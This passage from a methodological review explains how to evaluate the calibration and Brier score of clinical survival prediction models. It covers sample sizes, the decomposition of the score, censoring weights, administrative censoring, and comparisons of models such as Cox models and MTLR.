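The Framingham score was clearly miscalibrated. The intervals for the pooled cohort equations and the revised equations overlapped too much to tell which set is better, and the intervals within race and sex subgroups were even wider. For Black men, the upper limit for the revised equations corresponded to a relative error of 60%. The estimator removes most of the bias but needs a lot of data. Yadlowsky and colleagues acknowledge that a grouped test had sometimes rejected the pooled cohort equations, while all their own intervals for these equations included zero.

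### How many patients, and what to report

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more, for testing a model on new patients. For a calibration curve, Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without. In smaller data sets, they consider it defensible to check only weak calibration.

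Even these numbers can leave a lot of uncertainty. In simulations of a model for diagnosing blood clots, *External validation of clinical prediction models* found that the 95% confidence interval for the slope had an average width of 0.46 with 100 events and 0.33 with 200. Riley and colleagues object to fixed rules because precision also depends on how spread out the predictions are. They recommend choosing the width of the confidence intervals first and calculating the sample size from it. For the covid-19 model, they aimed for a slope interval with a width of 0.3.

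The German breast cancer study had 285 events, more than the rules require, but its interval for the slope was 0.48 wide. Since the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, an interval 0.3 wide would have required about 2.6 times as many patients, or roughly 1,750 women.

McLernon and colleagues consider a graph of moderate calibration essential when testing a model on new patients, and treat O/E and the slope as supporting information. No agreed value of the ICI separates good from bad calibration, so Austin and colleagues think it is mainly useful for comparing models. Researchers vary widely in the values they accept. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied cardiovascular models to four million people in the UK and treated an ICI of 0.5 points as a loss of calibration. A further model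 reduced the ICI to 0.1 points. The better model in the heart failure study had an ICI of 6.5 points.

Developers of a Cox model need to publish its baseline survival probability at the horizon along with its coefficients. McLernon and colleagues note that many reports leave out the baseline survival, so other researchers cannot fully check the model's calibration.

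## The Brier score when every outcome is known

A calibration curve compares predictions with the average outcome of many patients. The Brier score starts from individual patients, so it needs no groups and no smoothing. Brier introduced it in 1950 to check weather forecasts. We assume again that we know whether every patient was alive at the horizon t\*. The score is then

BS(t\*) = (1/n) · sum of (1[T_i > t\*] − S(t\*|x_i))² over all patients,

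where 1[T_i > t\*] is 1 if patient i was alive at the horizon and 0 otherwise. A patient with a predicted survival probability of 70% adds 0.3², or 0.09, by living and 0.7², or 0.49, by dying. Lower scores are better, and the possible range is 0 to 1.

### Coding the outcome

The outcome and the prediction must refer to the same event. We can code survival as 1 and use the predicted probability of survival, or code death as 1 and use the predicted probability of death. Both give the same score, because switching only changes the sign of each difference before we square it.

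Mixing the two codings gives a wrong score. The formula that Haider and colleagues printed in their 2018 preprint and the 2020 journal version subtracts the survival probability from an indicator of death. Under that formula, a patient who lived after a prediction of 90% survival would add 0.81 instead of 0.01, and a model that predicted every outcome correctly and with certainty would score 1. They write that such a model scores 0, so the error is probably only in the printed formula. Anyone who copies the formula into software could easily miss the error, because a prediction of 50% for everyone scores 0.25 either way. It is safer to test the code with a patient who lived after a prediction of 100% survival, who should add 0.

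From here on, 1 means death and p is the predicted risk.

### Why the true risk gets the best expected score

Suppose a patient's true risk is q and a model predicts p. With probability q the patient dies and adds (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q the patient lives and adds p². The expected contribution is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term, q(1 − q), does not depend on the prediction. The second is zero if p = q and positive otherwise, so only predicting the true risk gives the lowest expected score.

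A scoring rule is proper if its expected value is best when the forecaster states the true probability, and strictly proper if no other prediction does as well. The Brier score is strictly proper. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, class the AUC as proper but not strictly proper, because wrong probabilities that rank patients in the right order get the same AUC as the true ones.

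The errors must be squared because otherwise a forecaster could improve the score by exaggerating. Without squaring, the score would be the average distance between prediction and outcome. For a patient with a true risk of 70%, a prediction of 70% would have an expected distance of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a prediction of 100% would have an expected distance of only 0.30. With squaring, the 70% prediction has the better expected score, 0.21 compared with 0.30.

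The formula also shows that modest errors raise the expected score only slightly. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, points out that a prediction ten percentage points too high adds only 0.01, whatever the true risk. But if the true risk rises from 10% to 20%, the expected score of a prediction equal to the true risk rises from 0.09 to 0.16. The score can therefore depend far more on the patients' true risks than on the quality of the predictions.

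The Brier score penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. If the true risk is 10%, a prediction of 0% has an expected score of 0.10 and a prediction of 25% has an expected score of 0.1125. The 0% prediction scores better because it is closer to the true risk, but a patient might prefer the 25% prediction to being told there is no risk.

### Calibration and refinement

The same algebra works with observed shares in place of true risks. Take the n_k patients who all have the predicted risk p_k, and let o_k be the share of them who died. Their average squared error is exactly (p_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k). Averaging over all the groups gives

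BS = sum of (n_k/n) · (p_k − o_k)² + sum of (n_k/n) · o_k(1 − o_k).

The first sum is the calibration term, which is zero if every group's observed risk equals its prediction. The second is the refinement term, which is small if the model sorts patients into groups where nearly everyone dies or nearly everyone lives.

Suppose a model divides 100 patients into two groups of 50, and 10 die in the first and 30 in the second. The observed risks of death are 20% and 60%. The table shows how four sets of predictions would score.

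| Predicted risks | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 60% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 15% and 65% | 0.0025 | 0.20 | 0.2025 |
| 40% for everyone | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 5% and 90% | 0.056 | 0.20 | 0.256 |

The three models that separate the groups rank patients identically, with an AUC of 0.71. But the one that predicts 5% and 90% has a worse Brier score than a model that predicts a 40% risk for all 100 patients, because its calibration errors raise the score more than its ranking lowers it.

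The model that predicts 15% and 65% is slightly miscalibrated, while the constant prediction of 40% is perfectly calibrated. The miscalibrated model still has the better (lower) Brier score, because distinguishing higher-risk from lower-risk patients improves its score more than its five-point errors worsen it. A lower Brier score therefore doesn't always mean better calibration.

Two models can also have the same score but very different calibration. Hoessly simulated 1,000 patients whose true risks were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One set of predictions was ten percentage points too high for everyone, and the other was ten points too high or too low at random. Both had a median Brier score of 0.176. The first set overestimated the average risk by 9.5 points, rather than ten, because predictions were capped at 100%. The second set got the average right and is almost perfectly calibrated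 except near the ends of the range. Among patients with a predicted risk of 50%, for example, half have a true risk of 40% and half 60%, averaging 50%. The first set's errors raise the calibration term of the score, while the second set's raise the refinement term.

Refinement can be divided further. If o is the share of all patients who died, then

refinement = o(1 − o) − sum of (n_k/n) · (o_k − o)².

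The first part, often called uncertainty, depends only on how common death was. The second, which Zhu and colleagues call discrimination, measures how far the groups' observed risks are from the overall risk. In the example, uncertainty is 0.24 and discrimination is 0.04.

Most models give nearly every patient a different prediction, so we have to group similar predictions and use their average, which makes the split only approximate. Zhu and colleagues consider the discrepancy small enough to ignore in most applications, but opposite errors within a wide group can still cancel out. In the earlier example of 50 patients, putting everyone in one group makes the calibration term zero and the total 0.24, whereas the actual Brier score, which uses each patient's own prediction, is 0.2585.

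### What counts as a low score

Predicting 50% for everyone always scores 0.25, which many papers use as a reference, but this is a poor reference when the event is rare. If 5% of patients die, predicting a 5% risk of death for everyone scores 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475, even though it doesn't distinguish between patients. Predicting 30% for everyone scores 0.11, which is still well below 0.25 although the predicted risk is six times too high.

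*MultiSigBERT* (Minchella, Chrétien and colleagues, 2026) makes this mistake. It predicts the survival of cancer patients from their medical reports, and states that a score substantially below 0.25 "indicates good calibration". The model's integrated Brier score, which is an average over three years of follow-up, was about 0.13. This average includes early times when few patients have died and almost any sensible prediction scores well. If 30% of a group died at a steady pace over three years, giving every patient the group's survival curve would produce an integrated score of 0.12. The paper compares its model with three others but not with such a curve, so we can't tell how much of the 0.13 is due to the model. Even a good result in that comparison would not establish calibration, for the reasons above.

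A fairer reference is the score from predicting the overall observed risk for everyone, o(1 − o). The scaled Brier score measures the improvement on it:

scaled score = 1 − BS / (o(1 − o)).

*The index of prediction accuracy* (Kattan and Gerds, 2018) proposed this measure under that name. It is 100% if every prediction is certain and correct, 0% if the model does only as well as predicting the overall risk for everyone, and negative if it does worse. In the example with two groups, predictions of 20% and 60% score 17%, 15% and 65% score 16%, and 5% and 90% score −7%. Predicting a 30% risk for everyone in a population where 5% die scores −132%.

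Even a perfect model usually has a scaled Brier score far below 100%. Hoessly fitted models of osteoporosis and smoking to data from a US health survey, treated the fitted risks as true, and simulated outcomes from them. About 7% of people had osteoporosis and 26% smoked. The true risks had median Brier scores of 0.054 for osteoporosis and 0.168 for smoking, or scaled scores of about 17% and 13%. People's risks were too similar for any model using the same information to do better.

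These simulations also show why scores from different populations are hard to compare. When Hoessly added ten points to everyone's predicted osteoporosis risk, the score rose only to 0.064, much lower than the perfect smoking model's 0.168. The problem remains even when the event is equally common in both populations. In two simulations where half the people had the event, predictions with random errors of up to 20 points scored 0.179 when true risks were evenly spread, while perfect predictions scored 0.200 when true risks clustered around the middle.

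A perfect model's score also varies by chance. With 300 patients and true risks spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the middle 95% of its scores ran from 0.144 to 0.190. With risks between 0 and 20%, perfect predictions in 6% of samples scored worse than predicting the overall observed risk for every patient. A score of exactly 0 requires every prediction to be 0% or 100% and correct, so it is more likely to indicate an error in the data or the code than a perfect model.

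We can also compare a score with the one the model should get if its own probabilities are right, which is the average of p(1 − p). Predictions of 5% and 90% should score about 0.07, but in the example they scored 0.256, so they were much too confident. Spiegelhalter turned this comparison into a test in 1986. As Zhu and colleagues explain, it divides the gap between the two scores by the gap's standard error under perfect calibration:

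Z = sum of (y − p)(1 − 2p) / √(sum of (1 − 2p)² · p(1 − p)),

where y is 1 for a patient who died and 0 for one who lived. Values beyond about ±2 are evidence of miscalibration. For the predictions of 5% and 90%, Z is 8.6, and for those of 15% and 65% it is 1.2. The test needs no groups, but errors in different parts of the risk range can cancel out, and errors at predictions near 50% barely count because 1 − 2p is close to zero there.

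### Does a better score mean a more useful model?

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) argues for the claim in its title using examples. In one, a surgeon operating on a cancer has to decide whether to remove nearby lymph nodes as well. The cancer has spread to the nodes in 20% of patients. Removing healthy nodes does relatively little harm, but leaving cancer behind leads to a recurrence.

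They judge tests and models by net benefit, which is

share of patients treated correctly − share treated unnecessarily × τ/(1 − τ).

Here τ is the risk above which treatment is worthwhile. A threshold of 5% means a missed case is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, so the harm of each unnecessary treatment is 1/19 of the benefit of a correct one.

One of their tests detects 50% of patients whose cancer has spread and gives a correct negative result to 95% of those whose cancer hasn't. The other detects 95% of the first group and gives a correct negative result to 50% of the second. They also take a model with an AUC of 0.75 and shift its predictions up or down. In the table, the prediction for each test result is the share of patients with that result whose cancer has spread.

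| Test or model | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at 5% (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Test that detects 50% of cases | 0.117 | 0.098 |
| Test that detects 95% of cases | 0.139 | 0.169 |
| Model with risks too low | 0.154 | 0.148 |
| Model with risks too high | 0.171 | 0.158 |

In both pairs, the option with the better Brier score has the lower net benefit. The comparison of the tests slightly understates the first test's net benefit, because it assumes that surgeons treat only patients who test positive. The risk after a negative result on that test is still about 12%, so a surgeon who acted on this probability would treat everyone, for a net benefit of 0.158. This is lower than the second test's net benefit, so the objection holds.

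Zhu and colleagues explain the disagreement. Suppose that at a threshold τ, an unnecessary treatment counts as a loss of τ and a missed case as a loss of 1 − τ, the same trade-off as in net benefit. A patient who would live adds a loss only at thresholds below the predicted risk p, where the doctor treats. Adding up τ from 0 to p gives p²/2. A patient who would die adds a loss only at thresholds above p, and adding up 1 − τ from p to 1 gives (1 − p)²/2. Each total is half of that patient's contribution to the Brier score, so the Brier score is twice the average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 100%, weighted equally. For the lymph nodes, thresholds such as 50% or 90% make no medical sense, but they account for much of the score.

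They propose giving more weight to the thresholds that doctors and patients would plausibly use. In a simulation of a million people, two correctly specified models had the same AUC (0.831) and the same scaled Brier score (37%), but their net benefits at a threshold of 30% were 0.327 and 0.384. Their Brier scores also differed when weighted towards low thresholds (0.096 and 0.073).

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, reply to Assel and colleagues with a simpler version, which averages the loss from wrong decisions equally and only over a chosen range of thresholds. When they repeated the 2017 comparisons, its rankings closely matched those given by net benefit at a 5% threshold. They also compared four models of breast cancer risk, which doctors use to decide whether to offer the preventive drug tamoxifen. Recommended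 thresholds run from 1.66% to 3%. One model, which they had trained with a 2% threshold in mind, had the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for each of the others) but the lowest average loss within the recommended range.

These replies explain the objection more than they refute it, since they also replace the ordinary score when the purpose is to guide treatment. Restricting the thresholds also means that the score of Flores and colleagues can't distinguish a predicted risk of 10% from one of 50% when the decision is made at 3%, because both lead to the same decision. A woman who asks about her risk would want to know which is right. Net benefit at a single threshold has the same limitation. Zhu and colleagues exaggerated the predictions of their better model without moving anyone across the 30% threshold, so that a patient with a true risk of 50%, for example, got a prediction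 of 73%. The net benefit stayed at 0.384, while the scaled Brier score fell from 37% to 29%.

Assel and colleagues accept that the Brier score measures the overall quality of predictions, and have used it in the early stages of building models. They object to using it to decide whether a test or model should enter practice. Counting all thresholds is easier to defend when a model is meant to tell patients their probability of survival, because different patients may use that number for different decisions or for none.

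### When to report the score, the curve or both

The Brier score is better than a Hosmer-Lemeshow p-value or a calibration curve for choosing between models that predict the same outcome at the same horizon, provided that researchers calculate it on the same patients. The p-value can't rank models, and the curve doesn't measure how well a model separates high-risk patients from low-risk ones. The scaled Brier score is easier to interpret, but readers also need the overall observed risk to know what it was scaled by.

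The curve is necessary for deciding whether patients can take a predicted risk of 30% at face value, because the score does not show whether the risks are too high or too low, or for whom. A developer also needs this information to correct a model's probabilities.

A study of a model that will give probabilities to patients should report both its calibration and its Brier score. McLernon and colleagues recommend a calibration curve and a scaled Brier score, plus net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds if the model is meant to guide treatment. Their breast cancer model was well calibrated in the German patients, with an average error of 3 percentage points. Its Brier score was 0.225, and the reference score was 0.25 because about half the women had a recurrence or died within five years. The scaled score was therefore only 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 16%. An error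 of 3 percentage points adds only 0.0009 to a Brier score, so the low scaled score is mainly due to how weakly the model separated the women's risks.

The model also had no net benefit over giving chemotherapy to everyone at any threshold from 14% to 23%, the range they considered reasonable. This is because its published formula gives any woman with an affected lymph node a predicted risk of at least 25%. All the German women had affected nodes, so the model would have recommended chemotherapy for every one of them at those thresholds.

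## The Brier score when some patients are censored

We can't calculate a squared error for a patient who left the study before the horizon. The usual solution is to give that patient no weight and some of the other patients extra weight.

### The formula of Graf and colleagues

Graf and colleagues (1999) introduced this version of the score in *Assessment and comparison of prognostic classification schemes for survival data*. Let G(t) be the probability that a patient's censoring time is later than t. The score is

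BS(t\*) = (1/n) · sum of w_i · (y_i − p_i)² over all patients,

where p_i is the predicted risk, y_i is 1 for death by the horizon and 0 for survival, and w_i is the censoring weight:

- 1/G just before the time of death, for a patient who died by t\*
- 1/G(t\*), for a patient still under follow-up after t\*
- 0, for a patient censored before t\*.

We estimate G with the Kaplan-Meier method, but reverse the roles, so that leaving the study is the event and death ends the observation. The calculation below uses the ten patients from the grouped test and a horizon of 12 months.

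| Month | What happens | Followed just before | Factor | G afterwards | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Death | 10 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Patient leaves | 9 | 8/9 | 0.889 | 0 |
| 7 | Death | 8 | none | 0.889 | 1.125 |
| 8 | Patient leaves | 7 | 6/7 | 0.762 | 0 |
| 9 | Patient leaves | 6 | 5/6 | 0.635 | 0 |
| 10 | Death | 5 | none | 0.635 | 1.575 |
| 12 | Four patients alive | 4 | none | 0.635 | 1.575 each |

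The weights add up to 10, the number of patients. The three deaths have a total weight of 3.7, so the weighted risk is 37%, the same as the Kaplan-Meier estimate.

Suppose a model gave all ten patients a 40% risk of death. The squared error is 0.36 for each death and 0.16 for each survivor, so the score is (3.7 × 0.36 + 6.3 × 0.16)/10, or 0.234. Counting the three censored patients as alive would give 0.220, and leaving them out would give 0.246.

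*Brier scores and the redistribute-to-the-right algorithm* (Therneau, 2023) shows that we can get the same weights without calculating G. We split each censored patient's weight among those who remain, as in the first Kaplan-Meier example. When the patient leaves at month 5, each of the eight who remain gains one eighth, so the death at month 7 counts as 1.125.

Therneau also warns of a common coding error when a death and a departure are recorded at the same time. By convention the death comes first, so its weight should use G just before that time. If the patient who left at month 8 had left at month 7 instead, using G after the departure would give the death at month 7 a weight of 1.31 instead of 1.125, and the weights would add up to 10.19 instead of 10. The documentation of scikit-survival's Python function *sksurv.metrics.brier_score* gives the formula with G at the time of death, which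 produces the same weight only if nobody leaves at that time.

With censored data, the reference for the scaled Brier score is the score from giving everyone the Kaplan-Meier risk. For the ten patients it is 0.37 × 0.63, or 0.233. This reference has the form o(1 − o), so it can't exceed 0.25, and a higher value indicates an error in the code. Therneau's example gives a reference score of 0.282 for 2,982 women with breast cancer, 62 of whom were censored before the four-year horizon. The printed code uses each woman's status at the end of her follow-up instead of at four years, so it counts a woman whose cancer returned in year six as having had the event by year four.

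### Why the weights work

Take a patient whose true risk of dying by the horizon is q. If this patient would die at time u, the death enters the score only if the patient is still under follow-up, which has probability G(u). It then counts 1/G(u) times, so on average it counts once. The same is true of survival to the horizon. If f(u) is the density of the patient's time of death, then

expected weight on death = ∫ f(u) · G(u)/G(u) du from 0 to t\* = q,

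expected weight on survival = (1 − q) · G(t\*)/G(t\*) = 1 − q.

The expected contribution is therefore q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², the same as without censoring, so predicting the true risk still gives the best expected score.

This calculation makes three assumptions. First, multiplying f(u) by G(u) assumes that the time of leaving is unrelated to the time of death. Second, the two G's cancel only if the one in the weight equals the patient's actual chance of still being followed. Third, G(t\*) has to be greater than zero. If a study closes after four years, nobody can be observed to survive five years, so no patient can receive the extra weight.

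In practice we have to estimate G. Gerds and Schumacher (2006) proved that the score of Graf and colleagues is still consistent if censoring is independent of the patients' characteristics. Consistent means that the score approaches the true expected Brier score as the number of patients grows. They also proved that a modified score, whose weights come from a regression model of censoring, is consistent if that model is correct. The modified score only requires censoring and death times to be independent among patients with the same characteristics.

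### When some kinds of patient leave sooner

Using one Kaplan-Meier estimate of G for everyone can give a wrong model a better score than the correct one. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example with a million simulated people. Everyone has the same survival curve, with a 67% chance of living four years (taking the unit of time to be a year). One person in ten never leaves the study. The others stay for one year on average, and only 1.8% of them would still be under follow-up at four years.

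The true probabilities had a Brier score of 0.220 at four years. A false model, which gave the people who leave early a 37% chance of survival instead of 67%, had a better score of 0.204. (Calculating the expected scores directly from the described set-up gives 0.221 and 0.190, which is an even bigger advantage for the false model.)

The pooled estimate of G at four years is 11.6%, so every survivor gets a weight of 8.6. For a survivor from the group that leaves early, that is only about a sixth of the correct weight, which is 1/0.018, or about 55. Early deaths in that group get nearly the right weight (1.55 instead of 1.65 at six months) because fewer people have left by then. Since the score underweights the group's survivors much more than its early deaths, the prediction with the best expected score for this group is a survival probability of about 34%, half the true figure.

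The remedy is to estimate G separately for different kinds of patient. Therneau suggests dividing a departing patient's weight only among similar patients, such as others of the same sex, or fitting a Cox model in which leaving is the event. *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences* (2026) uses such a Cox model. *Calibrated Transfer Learning for Survival Prediction and Treatment Inference* (2026) uses a separate Kaplan-Meier estimate for each treatment group, and notes that this generally isn't enough if leaving also depends on other characteristics.

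Rindt and colleagues object that this remedy is circular. To judge one survival model we need a second model, for censoring, and then we have to decide which censoring model is best. They think this is why researchers often keep the Kaplan-Meier estimate. Researchers could also choose a censoring model that favours one of the survival models they compare, so it is safer to fix the censoring model before looking at any scores and to use the same weights for every survival model.

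Weights from a regression model may not add up to the number of patients. In *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, Kvamme and Borgan (2019) therefore divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which keeps the score between 0 and 1.

### Very large weights

If only 2% of patients would still be under follow-up at the horizon, each survivor has a weight of 50. In a test on 200 patients, the score would then depend on about four people. A flexible censoring model can also produce a tiny G for a single patient, whose error could dominate the score.

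Researchers often limit the weights. Kvamme and Borgan describe a maximum of 100, so that no patient can represent more than 100 patients. *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences* uses a minimum of 0.02 for G, which limits the weights to 50.

Limiting the weights makes the score more stable but can also bias it. Suppose every patient has a true risk of 40%, all the deaths happen before anyone leaves, and G at the horizon is 0.02. Each survivor should have a weight of 1/0.02, or 50, so a maximum weight of 20 gives them only 40% of the weight they should have. The predicted risk with the best expected score is then 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4), or 62.5%.

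If an earlier horizon still suits the decision, using it avoids the problem. *Calibrated Transfer Learning for Survival Prediction and Treatment Inference* does not report a score at times when G is below 0.05.

A related problem arises when a study follows everyone for exactly five years and the horizon is also five years, because all the survivors are then censored at the horizon. A program that requires follow-up beyond t\* would give them no weight, and its estimate of G(t\*) would be zero. The same paper counts these patients as survivors and uses G just before the horizon.

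### When the entry date reveals the censoring time

Many studies end on a fixed date, so a patient's maximum follow-up depends on when they joined. Censoring caused by the study's end is called administrative censoring. It may be unrelated to health, but Kvamme and Borgan show that it can still make the weighted score misleading if the model can infer the entry date from the patient's characteristics.

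Suppose 200 patients each have a 25% risk of dying within three years and a 40% risk of dying within five. Half joined at least five years before the study closed, and half joined three years before. Of the early entrants, 40 die within five years and 60 survive. Of the late entrants, 25 die within three years, and the other 75 are censored when the study closes.

A correct model predicts a five-year risk of 40% for everyone, while an absurd model predicts 40% for early entrants and 100% for late entrants. No late entrant can be observed alive at five years, so the only known outcomes in that group are the 25 deaths, which the absurd model predicts perfectly.

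| Version of the score | Correct model | Absurd model |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan-Meier weights | 0.240 | 0.195 |
| Weights based on entry date | 0.264 | 0.192 |
| Administrative Brier score | 0.240 | 0.240 |

Basing the weights on entry date doesn't help here, although it would if some kinds of patient only tended to leave sooner. For late entrants, G is 1 until year three and 0 afterwards, so each of the 125 known outcomes gets a weight of 1 and the 75 censored patients get 0, which amounts to leaving them out.

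The last row shows the administrative Brier score, proposed by Kvamme and Borgan. It is the ordinary, unweighted score, calculated only on patients whose possible follow-up reaches the horizon. It therefore leaves out all 100 late entrants, including the 25 who died. The absurd model no longer has an advantage, but it isn't penalised either, because the score excludes the patients for whom it is wrong.

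A model can learn such predictions by accident. Some developers remove everyone censored before the horizon and then train a yes-or-no classifier, so the only late entrants left are those who died. In one simulation, Kvamme and Borgan gave everyone the same survival curve and trained two neural networks this way on 10,000 people. The network given the censoring times as an input learned to predict a survival probability near zero after each person's censoring time. It had a better weighted score than the true survival curve, whether the weights came from the Kaplan-Meier estimate or from the true censoring times.

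They meant this as a worst case. When they made the censoring times a complicated function of the patients' characteristics, a survival model that handled censoring properly beat the classifier on every score except the one using the true censoring times. With a simpler function, the classifier again got better weighted scores, although its predictions were worse.

The problem also seemed to occur in real data on customers of KKBox, a music streaming service, where the event was cancelling a subscription. With Kaplan-Meier weights, the classifier scored better than the survival model at later times, but the survival model did better on the administrative score. With weights from a neural network, the result depended on the maximum weight allowed. Kvamme and Borgan think such problems are unlikely with classical statistical models, which are less able to reconstruct a censoring time from other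 information.

The administrative score requires the possible censoring time of every patient, including those who died, and it doesn't cover patients who move away or withdraw. It is also calculated only from patients who joined early enough that they could have been followed to the fixed time, and their treatment may have differed from that of more recent patients.

### Is the weighted score proper?

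Without censoring, the Brier score is strictly proper. Rindt and colleagues say that the weighted version isn't proper. They require the true survival curve to have the best expected score under every pattern of censoring, and the weighted score fails this requirement in their example with a million people. But they also prove that the weighted score is proper if censoring is independent of the patients' characteristics and G is exactly right. They attribute the failure to the difficulty of estimating the weights, not to the score.

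They recommend the right-censored log-likelihood instead. It uses the logarithm of the predicted density at the time of death for a patient who died, and the logarithm of the predicted probability of surviving to the last contact for a censored patient. It is proper without an estimate of G if censoring and death times are independent given the patient's characteristics. But it requires a full predicted curve, so we can't calculate it for a model that gives only a five-year probability.

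*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) instead censors the forecast in the same way as the data before scoring it. Suppose first that we know a patient's censoring time c. If c is after the horizon, we can see the outcome, and the patient adds the ordinary squared error. If c is before the horizon, neither the censored forecast nor the censored data contain information about survival to t\*, and the patient adds 0 whatever the prediction was.

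For a patient who died under observation, we usually don't know when follow-up would have ended. We only know that it would have been after the death. Jonkers and colleagues therefore average over the possible censoring times. The chance that this patient would still have been under follow-up at the horizon is G(t\*)/G(Y), where Y is the time of death and G(Y) is the value just before it. The contributions are

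- (1 − p)² · G(t\*)/G(Y) for a death by the horizon
- p² for a patient followed beyond the horizon
- 0 for a patient censored earlier.

The death at month 3 counts as 0.635, because a patient alive at month 3 had a 63.5% chance of still being followed at month 12. The death at month 7 counts as 0.714, and the death at month 10 and the four survivors count as 1 each. For a prediction of 40%, the weighted squared error averaged over all ten patients is 0.149. Dividing by G(t\*), which is 0.635, gives 0.234, the score from Graf and colleagues' formula.

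The two versions differ only in this division. The division does not depend on the prediction, so the true risk gets the best expected score in both. If G differs between patients, the division changes how much each patient counts, so the two versions could rank two imperfect models differently.

Their proof uses each patient's own G, while the example of Rindt and colleagues uses a pooled one, so the two don't contradict each other. The proof also requires censoring and death times to be independent given the characteristics. It covers only horizons that some patients of each kind can be followed to, since a five-year probability can't be checked with any score if follow-up lasts two years.

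In simulations, they compared the true forecast with four wrong ones under each of four censoring patterns, and their version of the Brier score always ranked the true forecast first. They also tested an earlier type of score, which recalculates its weights from each forecast being scored. One Brier score of this type ranked the true forecast second under one pattern and last under another.

Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022), in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, make the stronger claim that even if G is known exactly and censoring is entirely random, the score favours survival probabilities that are too low whenever some patients would never have the event and some would never be censored. This conflicts with the calculation of the expected weights, which does not depend on what happens after the horizon, apparently because their formula for the expected score leaves out patients who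 have neither the event nor a censoring time. Those patients are alive and under follow-up at t\*, so the score counts them as survivors, and including them removes the bias.

They also report simulations in which the score performed poorly at late horizons. Very large weights could explain this even if the score is proper.

### Averaging over many horizons

With censored data, the integrated Brier score averages the weighted score up to some limit t_max:

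IBS = (1/t_max) · ∫ BS(t) dt from 0 to t_max.

According to Rindt and colleagues, t_max is typically the longest follow-up time in the data, where G is smallest and the weights are largest. Zobolas and colleagues suggest stopping earlier, for example at the 80th percentile of follow-up times, and testing on at least 50 to 100 patients.

### When leaving is related to survival

These weights don't correct the score if patients leave because they are getting worse in ways that the data don't record. Suppose the three patients who left at months 5, 8 and 9 all died before month 12. There would then be six deaths instead of an estimated 3.7, and the prediction of 40% would have a true score of 0.28. If all three lived to month 12, the true score would be 0.22. The weighted score is 0.234 in both cases.

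Lillelund and colleagues argue that this bias may affect models differently even when they are tested on the same data, particularly if they make different assumptions about censoring, so comparisons between them may not be meaningful. The bias can even reverse a comparison, as happens with the ten patients if a second model gives everyone a risk of 60%.

| What happened to the three who left | Score for 40% | Score for 60% |
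|---|---|---|
| All lived to month 12 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Unknown (weighted score) | 0.234 | 0.286 |
| All died by month 12 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The weighted score prefers the first model, but the second is better if all three patients died.

Such censoring can make the model itself worse, as in the simulation of Cox models by Lillelund and colleagues, where the integrated Brier score nearly tripled. They always drew death times from the same distribution and ran 100 repetitions for each type of censoring. To make censoring depend on survival, they used a Clayton copula, a formula that links two random times without changing the distribution of either. They measured the strength of the link by Kendall's tau, which is 0 if the two times are unrelated and 1 if patients who would die later always have later censoring times. At a tau of 0.5, the patient who would die later also has the later censoring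 time in 75% of pairs.

| Censoring | Patients censored | True integrated Brier score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.6% | 0.090 | 0.040 |
| Explained by the characteristics | 68.4% | 0.084 | 0.037 |
| Dependent, tau 0.25 | 70.3% | 0.132 | 0.096 |
| Dependent, tau 0.50 | 72.4% | 0.199 | 0.144 |
| Dependent, tau 0.75 | 74.6% | 0.245 | 0.157 |

These scores use the true death times, so the increase shows that the Cox model's predictions became worse after it was trained on misleading data. The increase doesn't measure the error of the weighted score.

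They examined that error separately by comparing the true scores with those calculated from the censored data using Kaplan-Meier weights. The weighted score became more biased as censoring became less random, and they warn that such estimates can suggest an improvement while the model is getting worse. The results are for the score averaged over time, so we can't tell from them how large the error would be at a single time such as five years.

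One proposed correction replaces the Kaplan-Meier estimate inside the score with an estimate that allows for a link between death and censoring. Researchers must choose a family of copulas to use it, which Lillelund and colleagues call a strong assumption that usually can't be verified. The corrected scores have few theoretical guarantees, and the evidence for them comes mainly from experiments.

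Researchers can instead recalculate the score under several assumptions about the patients who left, as in the example of ten patients, and report whether the preferred model changes.

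## What comparisons of survival models have found

Lillelund and colleagues found in their survey that few comparisons of survival models include 1-calibration. Haider and colleagues tested several kinds of model on eight medical data sets at five time horizons and reported every p-value.

### Six models on eight data sets

They compared six ways of predicting a survival curve. The simplest was the Kaplan-Meier curve, which is the same for everyone. Two were Cox models, one ordinary and one regularised, which shrinks the weights of the patients' characteristics to limit overfitting. The others were a Weibull model, which assumes survival curves follow a particular formula; a random survival forest; and multi-task logistic regression (MTLR), which divides follow-up into intervals and estimates each patient's chance of dying in each one.

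For each data set, they split the patients into five parts, trained a model on four of them and predicted survival in the fifth, then repeated this until every patient had a prediction (five-fold cross-validation). They set the horizons at the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the survival times and used the D'Agostino-Nam test with ten groups. The table shows on how many of the eight data sets each model passed the test.

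| Model | 10th | 25th | 50th | 75th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTLR | 6 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Regularised Cox | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
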